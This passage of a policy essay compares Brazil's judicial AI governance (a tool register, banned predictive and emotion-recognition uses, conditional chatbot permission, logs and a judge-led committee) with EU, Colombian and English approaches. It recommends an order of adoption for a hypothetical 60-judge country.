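One of her arguments, that a council can adapt its rules faster than a legislature, has held up fairly well. In 2026 Brazil's Council changed the AI Committee's membership and approved a protocol on hidden instructions in filings. But it still hasn't settled whether draft judgments are high-risk, so being able to act quickly doesn't guarantee that it will deal with the hardest questions. The EU's legislators were not especially slow either, since they adopted the 2026 amendment the year after the Commission proposed it.

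### A national register

A register shows which AI tools exist and can stop courts from paying twice for the same one. Brazil's register, Sinapses, offers little evidence that this works, since most known projects were missing from it in late 2025.

Part of the problem was that the platform was designed for models that courts build themselves. Another country could avoid this by using a short form with fields for the tool's name, supplier, purpose, risk level and the person responsible. The EU has moved towards simpler registration. Providers that consider their systems exempt from the high-risk rules must still register them, but Lewis Silkin notes that the 2026 amendment simplified the information they have to give.

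A register of AI tools needs someone with authority over every court and a way to notice missing entries. The simplest way to notice them is to refuse payment for any AI tool that isn't registered. This would miss a judge's private subscription or a free pilot, but it would cover most tools that courts buy and wouldn't need special software.

### A list of banned uses

Some tools could do serious harm even when a judge reviews their output. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice traces Brazil's caution about predictive AI in criminal cases partly to *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing. A defendant can hardly challenge such a score without knowing how the company calculates it.

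Federal judges told the Institute that keeping AI out of criminal adjudication was deliberate. The Institute also names two exploratory sentencing projects that use historical data, but neither is in use. These findings are consistent with the bans working, though courts might have avoided such tools anyway. The Minas Gerais acquittal that contained a ChatGPT instruction shows that text from general chatbots can still end up in criminal judgments.

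A ban needs clear wording and a body with power over judges, but hardly any technology. It is also easiest to introduce early. Banning software that scores people's risk of reoffending, for example, causes little disruption if no court has bought it. Tamer relates Brazil's rules to the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a new technology is easy to control before people understand its harms but hard to control once they depend on it.

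Other countries should ban any such score that a judge consults, whether or not the written reasons mention it, to close the loophole in Brazil's wording. Brazil's ban on emotion recognition is worth copying unchanged, because the EU AI Act bans it only in workplaces and schools.

### Conditional permission for private tools

In Brazil and elsewhere, judges used chatbots before their institutions had rules for them. In a July 2024 survey of Colombia's judicial branch, about 30% of respondents had used AI for work, mostly free or commercial generative tools. Rules that permit AI use under certain conditions let these users ask for help and training.

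Ferrari suggests that a combination of court and private tools may last better than either alone. Later evidence is mixed. The São Paulo judge removes personal data with his court's software before using Claude, which shows that the conditions can work. But the office in Minas Gerais kept using ChatGPT after its court launched an assistant, which weakens the idea that people will switch to the official tool on their own.

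Training has more support. Ferrari reports exceptionally high demand for courses, and a federal court covering several states included AI in its training for 50 new judges in January 2025. But attendance doesn't show that people check their drafts.

Brazil's version depends on training schools, anonymisation software and someone to read each company's terms. A country without these should start with the English rule, which allows only public information in chatbots. It could relax the rule for a particular tool after checking that tool's contract.

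### Mandatory logs with optional disclosure

A log lets a court study AI use and investigate errors without publishing how each judge works. Ferrari defends optional disclosure by comparing AI with other forms of help. Brazilian judges don't have to say whether they discussed a case with colleagues, and a special notice about AI might make a sound decision look inferior.

One judge uses AI to check grammar, restructure text and occasionally brainstorm, but doesn't mention it in her decisions. She argues that disclosure by only a few judges would create uneven expectations, so courts need a common practice. Amazonas adopted one in July 2026 by making declarations mandatory, which supports her point about coordination but weakens the case for leaving disclosure optional. The low rate of disclosure in the Council's survey also weakens that case, because a common practice is unlikely to develop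 voluntarily when so few disclose.

The comparison with colleagues also fits AI help with grammar better than AI help with evidence. Other countries should copy the mandatory log but also require courts to tell the parties about any AI use that could affect the result. Colombia's rule goes further than necessary by requiring judges to disclose their prompts in every such case, which gives busy judges a reason to declare nothing.

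No published Brazilian figures show that the logs are complete or that auditors have used them to find errors. The logs depend on electronic case files, drafting tools connected to those files, and staff who can compare the records with the signed decisions. A court that works on paper could not log the use of AI automatically, but it could ask judges to declare it on a form.

### A committee led by judges

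A committee can interpret the rules and review risky tools without giving the government power over judges. Brazil's AI Committee, whose outside members can speak but not vote, met, surveyed the courts and planned a new register within months of starting. There is much less evidence that it has made any tool safer.

Brazil's approach also depends on a national council that can investigate judges itself. The Oxford Institute describes a judge who signed a clerk's ChatGPT draft containing invented case law, which led to a wrongful conviction. A regional inspectorate shelved the complaint, but the Council decided to investigate. A committee that could only advise the inspectorate could not have reopened the complaint.

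Of the five choices, the committee is the hardest to copy well. Ferrari notes that a judge who is also a programmer typically leads each court AI project in Brazil, with help from in-house technical teams, and few countries have as large a judiciary in which to find such people. A country that copies the committee should give outsiders votes and pay for independent testing from the start.

### Where a small country could start

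A hypothetical country has 60 judges, a supreme court that can issue binding instructions, and no judicial council. Its case system stores documents but can't record how anyone wrote them. Two technicians look after all the courts' computers.

A country without a council may still be able to regulate AI through its highest court. In Argentina, the Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Provincia de Buenos Aires, the province's highest court, issued its own resolution on AI, *Res. 1719* (2026). The judges recognise in the preamble that people already use AI both formally and informally. Whether another supreme court can do the same depends on the constitution it operates under.

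A country copying Brazil's rules should adopt the list of banned uses first. Its supreme court could write the list in a few days, and nobody would have to build any software. One sentence would cover most of it: "When preparing a decision, no judge or member of staff may consult software that predicts whether a person will offend, ranks people's credibility or detects emotions." A second sentence could ban any system whose results nobody can review or change.

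The finance office could enforce much of this by refusing to buy such software. A judge who asked a chatbot whether a defendant was likely to reoffend would be harder to catch, because there would be no purchase to block. But the rule would clearly forbid the question, and a defendant who discovered that the judge had asked it would have an obvious ground for complaint.

The main objection is that chatbots are the more urgent problem. If judges there used AI at the rate found in Colombia's 2024 survey, 18 of the 60 would already be using it, while the courts might not own a single scoring tool. This justifies adding a temporary rule to the same instruction that allows only public information to be entered into chatbots. But the country isn't ready to begin with Brazil's full system of conditional permission, because it lacks the training courses and anonymisation software to make it work.

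| Order | Choice | What the country needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Banned uses | A binding instruction from the supreme court |
| 2 | Register | A short form and one person to maintain it |
| 3 | Conditional permission for private tools | Training, contract checks and anonymisation software |
| 4 | Logs | A case system that can record AI use |
| 5 | Committee | Independent technical advice and enough members without a conflict of interest |

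Courts could set up the register next, within a few months, since a spreadsheet would be enough for a handful of tools. They should wait to add the log until they replace or upgrade their case system, when they can require it in the contract.

In a country with only 60 judges, a committee the size of Brazil's would take up a large share of the bench, and its members would often be reviewing tools that they or close colleagues use. The country could instead name one judge to lead on AI and share the cost of an outside tester with neighbouring countries. England and Wales have named such a judge, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).
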